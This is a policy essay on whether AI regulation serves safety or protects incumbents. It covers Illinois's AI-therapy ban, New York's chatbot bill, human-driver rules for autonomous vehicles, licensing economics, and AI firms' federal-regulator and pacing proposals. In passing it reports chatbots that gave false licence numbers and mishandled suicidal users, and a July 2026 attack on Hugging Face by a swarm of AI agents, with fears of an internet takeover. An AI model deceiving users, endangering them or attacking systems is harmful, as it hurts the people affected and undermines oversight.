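These definitions protect patients unevenly. A company that says its app treats depression breaks the law even if the app works, while a general chatbot that comforts depressed users but never calls this therapy may not be covered. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Ash, an app designed for mental health support, had blocked users in Illinois and was telling them that the law left general chatbots free to cause harm. Ash's maker has an interest in saying so, but many people in distress do use general chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week, or 0.15% of ChatGPT's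 weekly users, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The act's purpose clause mentions only protecting patients and their access to support. But in its announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department (IDFPR) promised to protect patients while "also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers publicly backed the bill, and the act reserves therapy for licensed social workers, among others.

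This evidence suggests capture by exclusion but does not establish it. A group that gains from the act supported it, and officials named that gain as an aim. But social workers also see the patients whom bad advice harms, so the association's support doesn't show that it wanted to protect its members' incomes. Whether the act serves the public interest depends on how dangerous AI therapy is.

### Documented harm, and one good trial

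Some of the dangers of using chatbots for mental health care are well documented. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help for eating disorders. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested several chatbots with messages that a therapist should recognise as warning signs, and found that human therapists handled such messages better. In one test, a user who had just lost a job asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and a therapy chatbot answered with the height of a bridge.

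Families have also sued over deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October 2026, claiming that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. These are allegations, and individual cases can't show how often chatbots harm or help people.

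A randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, gives better evidence of benefit. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth, who built the chatbot, published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They studied 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, significantly more than in the waiting-list group.

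The trial compared Therabot with no treatment, not with a therapist. The researchers also watched the conversations and could step in, which a company with millions of users might not do. The result supports a supervised product designed for therapy, but provides little evidence about general chatbots. Illinois bars the therapy product, the more promising of the two, because the act does not consider how well an AI system performs. The act also has no express exemption for clinical trials, which could discourage researchers from collecting the evidence legislators would need to revise it.

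The effect of the ban also depends on what patients would do without the app. Suppose 1,000 people in Illinois want to use one, and 300 of them would pay a therapist $2,000 a year if they couldn't. The ban preserves $600,000 a year of therapists' income. The other 700 would get no help, so therapists gain nothing from keeping the app away from them. These 700 people lose the most from the ban if the app works, but the ban protects them if the app is dangerous.

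### Why states license occupations, and what it costs

AI therapy is new, but states have been deciding who may do a job for well over a century. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) compiles the licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. The share of workers in licensed occupations rose from about 5% in 1950 to over 20%.

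Public safety explains part of the pattern. States were more likely to license occupations in which a mistake could seriously hurt a consumer, and they usually regulated those occupations earlier. Over time, they also licensed occupations for which the safety argument was weaker.

Professional associations also made regulation much more likely. The researchers studied nine occupations, including nurses, pharmacists and lawyers, and found that the chance of a state regulating an occupation rose by about 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association. Regulation had not been rising faster in those states just before the associations formed, which makes it more likely that the associations caused the change. Civil engineers were an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing, and the founding of their state associations had no visible effect.

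Between 1870 and 1940, occupations were also more likely to become regulated in places where they faced more competition from recent immigrants. AI systems are new competitors too, so the finding gives a reason to expect more demands for laws like the one in Illinois. The study, revised in June 2026, has not been peer-reviewed. It concludes that both public and private motives produced licensing laws, which fits a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists better than greed alone.

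In the data, states also seldom repealed a licence once they had adopted it, and they eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules, such as those that only protect a job title, with full licensing. If AI bans follow the same pattern, Illinois may keep its ban long after better systems exist.

The usual starting point for research on the effects of licensing is now Janna Johnson's 2026 review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which Conversable Economist recommends as an overview of the tradeoffs. The main estimates in this literature are:

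- Wages: licensed workers earn 8% to 15% more, according to FREOPP's *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth in America*. Part of the gap may reflect better training.
- Prices: Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* gives increases of 3% to 13%. On a therapy session that now costs $150, that would be about $4 to $17.
- Entry: licensing cuts an occupation's employment growth by about a fifth over a decade, according to a study cited in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020). An occupation that grew by 10% would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

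All three organisations favour looser licensing. Colorado is a useful test case because it stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983 while every other state continued. *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits*, from the Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigns against licensing, reports that the licence had raised funeral directors' wages by 11% to 12% and consumers' prices by 15%.

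The evidence that licensing improves quality is weaker. Econlib mentions a few studies that found some benefits for consumers from state licensing of physicians and midwives around 1900. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists a study in which licensing had a positive effect on complaints about estate agents, but also studies of dentists and nurse practitioners that found no effect on quality. Miron (2026), in the Cato Institute post *Freeing Workers to Work*, therefore goes a little too far in saying that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out bad providers.

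These studies compare people who work under stricter and looser rules. Even if a slightly less trained nurse does as well as a more trained one, a chatbot might not. The research is therefore good evidence that professions gain from keeping competitors out, but weak evidence about the safety of the AI systems they want to exclude.

### New York's bill on chatbots and professional advice

New York's S7263 would have covered far more professions than the Illinois act: medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering, architecture, psychology, social work, mental health counselling and law. It would not have covered accountants, whom New York also licenses.

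The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could have sued for actual damages. Whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot would have been liable, but a developer that only licensed its technology to someone else would not. OpenAI would therefore have been liable for ChatGPT, while a clinic would have been liable for the chatbot on its own website, even if it ran on OpenAI's model.

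Telling users that they were talking to a machine was no defence under the bill. Likewise, someone who diagnoses patients without a licence already commits a crime, even after admitting to having none. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) warned that the bill could stop a chatbot from explaining a lab result or summarising a clause in a lease. This overstated the bill's reach, because an unlicensed person may explain in general terms how a medicine works. But the line between information and diagnosis is unclear, and companies that feared lawsuits might have blocked useful answers.

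The association also claimed that users could sue without showing actual harm, although the bill let them recover only actual damages. The owner of an accurate chatbot would therefore have owed little in these private lawsuits. The rule was still stricter for chatbot owners than for professionals, who normally owe damages for bad advice only if they were negligent. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each harm 10 patients in 100,000 consultations, each patient loses $50,000, and four of the ten cases involve a mistake that a careful doctor would have avoided. The doctor would owe $200,000 for those four cases, while the chatbot's owner could owe $500,000 for all ten.

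### Who supported the bill, and how it changed

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored S7263, presented it as protection against fraud. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) wrote that chatbots had given users false medical licence numbers, and that people could still get general advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional. But the bill's official justification had the broader aim of ensuring that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals", as quoted in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026).

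*This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that Gonzalez also described the package of bills containing S7263 as protecting workers "from their companies' use of AI". The state president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported the package and said AI was no replacement for human judgement or jobs.

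The lawyers' response was more restrained than that article's title suggests. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the AI committee, speaking only for itself, backed the bill but criticised it for covering so many unrelated professions. It urged legislators to start with those where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk. A profession that simply wanted to keep out AI would have had little reason to ask for a narrower bill, though lawyers could expect to remain covered.

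Business groups asked for larger changes. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), dated 28 April, asked legislators to prohibit only impersonation, to exempt AI tools that professionals use, and to protect companies that clearly disclose that a chatbot is AI. The technology association had already objected to private lawsuits.

On 26 May legislators made the first of these changes and dropped the users' right to sue. The amended text from the New York State Senate bars an operator from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, so an accurate medical chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor could operate legally. The Attorney General could seek up to $15,000 a day. A disclaimer is still no defence, but an operator is not liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

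The amendment improved the bill in some ways but weakened its protection for consumers. The ban on impersonation matches what Gonzalez said she wanted, and it removes the advantage that the first text gave to professionals. But the new section gives an injured user no right to compensation, and the word "knowingly" lets companies argue that they didn't know what their chatbot was claiming. The amendment closely matches the requests, but no published document shows that they caused it.

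New York adopted neither version of S7263, so the bill is at most an attempt at capture. StateScoop reported that the original left its Senate committee by 6 votes to 0. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and held no floor vote over the summer. The bill lapses when the two-year session ends in December, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

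Other states have passed narrower laws. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) lists Nevada and Tennessee alongside Illinois as states that restrict AI in mental health care, while a Virginia bill as broad as the first S7263 died in committee. The newsletter also describes a federal case against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 order stopped the company from claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

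### A driver in the driverless truck

Truck and taxi drivers face the same kind of competition, and their unions are better organised than most professional associations. The Teamsters, whose members had shared the rents from trucking regulation before 1980, supported two California bills that would have required a trained human operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed AB 316 by large majorities in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

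Supporters argued that a loaded truck can kill many people and that a human could intervene if the software failed. Under AB 316, the state could have reconsidered the ban on driverless trucks after officials reported on their safety, in 2029 or later. But the report also had to cover the effect on transport jobs, so a truck with a perfect safety record might still have needed a human on board.

The requirement would have removed most of the reason to buy a driverless truck. Suppose a driver costs $90,000 a year and the automated system costs $40,000. A company that replaces the driver saves $50,000. If the law requires a human on board at the same pay, the company spends $130,000, or $40,000 more than with an ordinary truck. It will probably keep the ordinary truck, and the public will lose any safety benefit from automation.

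In his 2023 veto message, Newsom said the bill was unnecessary because California's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. He also told the state's labour agency to develop ways to reduce the effect on workers. In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would require companies to complete hundreds of thousands of test miles and obtain permits in stages before carrying goods without a driver.

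There is much less evidence about driverless trucks than about robotaxis. Aurora began running trucks without a driver in Texas in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Caution was reasonable when California debated its bills because so little data existed, but the case for waiting weakens as companies collect more.

### Robotaxis in Boston and New York

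Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began mapping Boston's streets in 2025 with humans at the wheel. That July, city councillors held a hearing on an ordinance that would require a study of robotaxis and a human safety operator in every vehicle. The local Teamsters and a union of app-based drivers supported the ordinance. They argued that robotaxis would destroy jobs and would be unsafe on Boston's narrow streets and in its winters.

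In New York, the unions only had to defend an existing state law, which requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. When the city let Waymo start testing cars in August 2025, it required a specialist in the driver's seat. In January 2026, Governor Hochul proposed allowing a limited number of commercial robotaxis outside New York City. The Transport Workers Union and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance opposed her plan. She withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

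Some taxi owners have a stake similar to that of the truckers who paid for federal certificates. New York taxi medallions, which let their owners operate a yellow cab, sold for more than $1 million in 2014 before competition from Uber and similar services sharply reduced their value. An owner who borrowed to buy a medallion may still be repaying the loan, and robotaxis could reduce the medallion's value further.

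Crash data have weakened the safety argument for a human driver, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo later published data covering 127 million miles through September 2025, which showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

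Waymo produced these comparisons itself, though the journal's reviewers checked the first one and the company publishes much of its data. Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the American average of about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles would produce about 1.6 deaths, and luck alone could explain a total of zero or three. Most of the miles also came from warm cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles. A low average can also hide particular faults. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin illegally passed stopped school buses.

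Boston could deal with these gaps by requiring tests in snow and on its own streets, and New York could allow a small trial and monitor the crash rate. A permanent human-driver rule would keep robotaxis out even if they passed such tests. The unions openly aim to save jobs, and they may plausibly have influenced the outcome in New York. But capture is not proven there, because old traffic law, doubts about safety and legislators' own sympathy for drivers could also explain why Hochul's proposal failed.

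### Standards and bans

One way to separate the safety motive from the protection of jobs is to ask whether a company could legally offer an AI system at least as safe as the people who now do the work. If it could, the law sets a standard; otherwise, the law bans the system regardless of its quality, and safety alone cannot justify a permanent ban.

| Rule | What a safe system would have to do | Type |
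|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Nothing would be enough | Ban |
| S7263, original text | Stay out of licensed practice, or risk damages | Ban, enforced mainly through damages |
| S7263, amended text | Never pose as a licensed professional | Standard |
| California's AB 316 | Carry a human until a state review | Ban, with a review |
| California's 2025 proposal for trucks | Complete test miles and obtain permits | Standard |
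| Boston's proposed ordinance | Carry a human | Ban |

Other states show that a standard is possible even for therapy. Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and protect the user's data. It also gives some legal protection to companies that document how they test for safety and involve licensed professionals in development. New York took a similar approach to children's use of companion chatbots in October 2026. The law Levy describes prohibits a dozen unsafe features but lets companies offer chatbots without them.

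A ban can still be justified when nobody knows how to measure safety. When Illinois acted, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any therapy chatbot based on generative AI, so the ban excluded no product that a regulator had found safe. In such cases, a legislature can set an expiry date or say what evidence would end the ban. The Illinois act doesn't specify any such evidence, but it could, for example, allow any system that did as well as licensed therapists in two independent trials and reliably referred suicidal users to a human.

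Legislators can also exclude competitors by setting a standard that is impossible to meet. A rule that robotaxis must never crash would in effect ban them, even though human drivers crash every day. Incumbents can achieve the same result by requiring tests that only their members may conduct or that small companies can't afford. The fairest standard is usually how well people do the work now, though legislators may reasonably ask more of software because a single fault can affect every copy at once.

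Legislators can also decide that protecting jobs is worth the drawbacks. Michelle Hinchey, a New York senator who co-sponsored S7263, did this openly in a separate bill, the Workforce Stabilization Act. According to Reason, it would require employers to assess the effect of AI on jobs, apply for permission to use it, and pay a surcharge for displacing workers. The bill could greatly slow useful technology, but voters can at least see whom it is meant to help. A charge on driverless miles that paid for drivers' retraining would also help workers while still letting passengers use the safer vehicle.

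## AI companies' proposals for a federal regulator

Technology companies mostly asked legislators in California and Brussels for lighter rules. But since 2023 the heads of several leading AI developers have also asked the US government to regulate their companies, which critics call capture by exclusion.

The details of a proposal are easier to judge than a chief executive's motives. They include whom the rules would bind, who would write the standards, who could block a model, and what a newcomer would have to do before competing.

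### From licences to waiting periods

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known early proposal at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He asked for a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Independent experts would check compliance. He added that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects.

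A licence resembles the certificate that truckers needed before 1980. If a start-up near the frontier has $300 million from investors and spends $20 million a month, a six-month wait for the agency's decision would use up $120 million, or 40% of its money, before it could sell anything. Meanwhile, its rivals would keep selling models they had already licensed. Congress never created the agency, and Altman retreated from the idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

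In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

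Anthropic's proposals are more detailed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from June 2026 that would bind only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, which escapes the full duties of California's SB 53. Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks, and proposes also requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Under the framework, a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model.

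That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, then agree on common standards and limits with other developers in democratic countries, while governments sought a global agreement.

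On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train, use internally or release a new frontier model, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body, or a third party it licenses, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
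3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The agency can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities can block a model that falls short.

The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each model before it helped build the next one.

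| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who would write the standards | Who could block a model | What a newcomer would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Developers above a set capability | A new federal agency | The agency | A licence application |
| A body on FINRA's pattern | Every firm in the regulated business | The body, with a government agency's approval | The body, by disciplining a member | Membership, fees and inspections |
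| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above 10^25 operations with high AI revenue or research spending | Government and industry, for evaluators | A government agency | Nothing until it passed both tests |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies | The companies, jointly | No power to block in the three steps | Standards that its rivals had written |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | A qualified agency | The agency | Tests, evaluators and a waiting period once it came near the frontier |

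The waiting period could help or hurt a newcomer, depending on how the law measured progress. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of a challenger and must wait three months before using each new model to build the next. If the wait applies only to models that advance the world's frontier, the challenger doesn't wait, and the gap shrinks to one month after one generation. If it applies to any model much better than the developer's own last one, both companies wait and the leader stays four months ahead. Anthropic's trial, which has a 14-day wait, uses the first version.

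### How FINRA works, and what self-regulation achieves

FINRA is a private organisation, but a brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join it. It oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, whose fees pay most of its costs. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

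The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises this work. FINRA must submit each new rule to the SEC, which usually invites public comment and can reject the rule. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA also enforces laws that Congress passed. Without such laws, an AI body could enforce only the industry's own standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's help.

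Some research supports that criticism. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. These figures do not show that a government agency would have done better, and the economists could calculate them only because FINRA publishes advisers' records.

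Self-regulation without penalties has a worse record. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve safety and cut pollution, but at first nobody outside the companies checked whether they did. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members were improving no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

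The best counterexample is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies created an institute that inspects and grades each of their nuclear plants. Its grades affect insurance costs, and executives see how their plants compare with others. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that it had made plants safer, but that it relied on the government's nuclear regulator, which could act against a company that ignored the institute.

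As with the nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI developer would probably bring strict rules for all. But the power companies mostly served separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want to share what they know. An AI body would also have very few members. If ten developers divided its costs equally, each would supply 10% of its income, so offending any of them would be risky.

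### Why an agreement to slow down raises antitrust questions

Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination among developers would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request as an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

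The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint commitment to slow AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

Such agreements can be profitable even if they make nobody safer. Suppose two developers would each spend $10 billion to finish their next model six months sooner. If both do, neither takes customers from the other. If they agree to wait, each saves $10 billion, and their customers wait six months longer for a better product. A court would have difficulty telling whether the companies agreed to wait for safety reasons or to save money.

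Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society told the US Supreme Court that it stopped engineers from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule, and only Congress could make an exception. Companies that agree to delay a technology can also harm the public directly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay developing pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

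Antitrust law already allows a company to delay its own model, and competitors to lobby together for a law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and limits damages if the companies have registered it. But Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial, and the Act is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

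*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, accept the findings of a shared auditor, or obey a law. *Coordinated Pausing* treats all four as versions of one scheme, but they carry different antitrust risks. A collective agreement carries the most risk, because the companies themselves decide to restrain competition. A legal requirement largely avoids that risk, because each developer is obeying the government rather than its competitors. The waiting period in Amodei's November essay therefore needs no antitrust waiver if Congress enacts it.

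Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has some basis in the history of trucking, where carriers used such an exemption to keep prices high.

### The charge of exclusion

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the most prominent accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In November 2026, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's second essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his warning that regulation for laboratories with many lawyers would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out.

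Supporters of open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anybody can run or modify them, worry more specifically that governments will restrict these models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture, and he feared that their warnings would lead to such restrictions.

Amodei's November principles give this worry some basis. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, notes that the proposed tests would include attempts to steal a model's weights. A developer that publishes its weights cannot protect them from theft, so if the agency requires such protection above a certain level of capability, it will in effect ban open models above that level. The safety argument for a ban is serious, because a developer cannot recall a published model or stop others from removing its safeguards. But a ban would also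 remove some of the cheapest competition for companies that keep their models closed. Hot Air puts the price of some Chinese open models at as little as a thirtieth of their American rivals'.

Amodei's proposals on China could also protect American developers, since they would weaken Anthropic's Chinese rivals even if their purpose is national security. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. He argues that a larger American lead would let companies develop AI more carefully.

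The draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress has drawn more criticism than the essays. Hot Air objects that the draft sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations, when current frontier models use about 10^27. California, New York and the federal FRONTIER Act all use 10^26, according to Hot Air and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The low threshold would still exempt nearly every start-up if the draft includes the revenue or spending test from Anthropic's June framework, but without that test the law could cover companies that had spent only tens of millions of dollars on training.

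Other parts of the draft would weaken the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the draft would displace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, let developers pay their own evaluators, and set a very high bar for blocking a dangerous model. Yet *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as writing that a federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

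The gap between what the company said publicly and what it gave legislators is the best evidence of intent in the dispute. It mostly suggests capture by weakening the rules, so critics who accuse Anthropic of trying to exclude rivals may be worried about the wrong danger. Because Congress has not passed the bill, this is at most attempted capture.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who specialises in antitrust and corruption, argued that AI companies want to escape ordinary law by getting a regulator of their own, gaining immunity for collusion and displacing state laws. She thinks companies can control a new regulator more easily than old institutions. Her description doesn't fit all of Amodei's later proposals, since he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the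 new rules. It fits the leaked draft's treatment of state laws better.

### The ties between Anthropic and its evaluators

Outside evaluators are central to Amodei's plan, but some critics say they are too close to his company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* singles out METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The article says METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

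Open Philanthropy disclosed some of these relationships when it published its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. It said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. It also said that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which received grants from Open Philanthropy and whose evaluation team became METR in 2023. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

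The personal ties are real, but they do not support Hot Air's claim that Anthropic, its founders and their associates directly control the institutions that would carry out the regulation. Old grants and a marriage don't give Anthropic the power to dismiss METR's staff or change its reports. METR also says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Still, a regulator should require METR to disclose such ties before it evaluates Anthropic or a competitor.

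A direct payment creates a more serious conflict of interest. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but the managers responsible for it would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

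Amodei's proposal would partly solve this problem, because the evaluators could be government employees. They could also come from private organisations licensed by the government, but if the developer still chose and paid them, they would have the same problem as Illinois's auditors.

### What the companies would give up

Anthropic's defenders can point to sacrifices it has already made. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others will follow, according to Mynavi News. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

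Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have met its original schedule, and critics on social media suggested that it had simply fallen behind. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei called for a slower race when his own company was winning it. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

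Anthropic wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but its own trial is 14 days. This difference also has two explanations. Even a sincere company would want the law to bind everybody, because a company that waits three months alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. A cynical company would also prefer to make only a small commitment until its competitors have to make a larger one too.

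Amodei says he has never intended to burden small companies, and that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier developers. The thresholds in the June framework are consistent with this. If a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research had ten embedded evaluators at $500,000 each, it would pay $5 million, or 0.5% of its research budget, while a small start-up would pay nothing. However, Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them from compliance burdens. For example, a small company might have to answer its customers' questions about rules that formally bind only its supplier.

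R Street Institute suggests that a company may also help write regulation because it expects something worse if it stays away, a motive that has little to do with newcomers. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A waiting period would hurt Anthropic far less than a ban, and some safety experts say Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

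### Accusations of capture as a tactic

A company that wants no rules can also gain by accusing others of capture. In a widely read essay from June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to warn that AI executives wanted the government to protect them from competition. His firm invests in AI companies, and he later became one of the main donors to Leading the Future.

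Others who made the accusation also had something to gain. Sacks was a venture capitalist whose firm held stakes in technology companies, and LeCun worked for Meta, which published open models at the time. Mistral was in a similar position when it warned European governments about entrenchment. These interests don't make the warnings false, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its warnings about AI false. For both sides, a legislator can check which clause would exclude or favour whom, and what each company requested in private.

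OpenAI's record shows that a company can support regulation in general while resisting the specific laws that would soon bind it, which is why private requests matter. Months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, OpenAI told EU officials that its main model should not count as high-risk. It also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks.

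### A public agency, and its own dangers

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert public agency instead of relying on an industry body. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data, so its work would extend well beyond a few frontier companies. They argue that the United States has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies.

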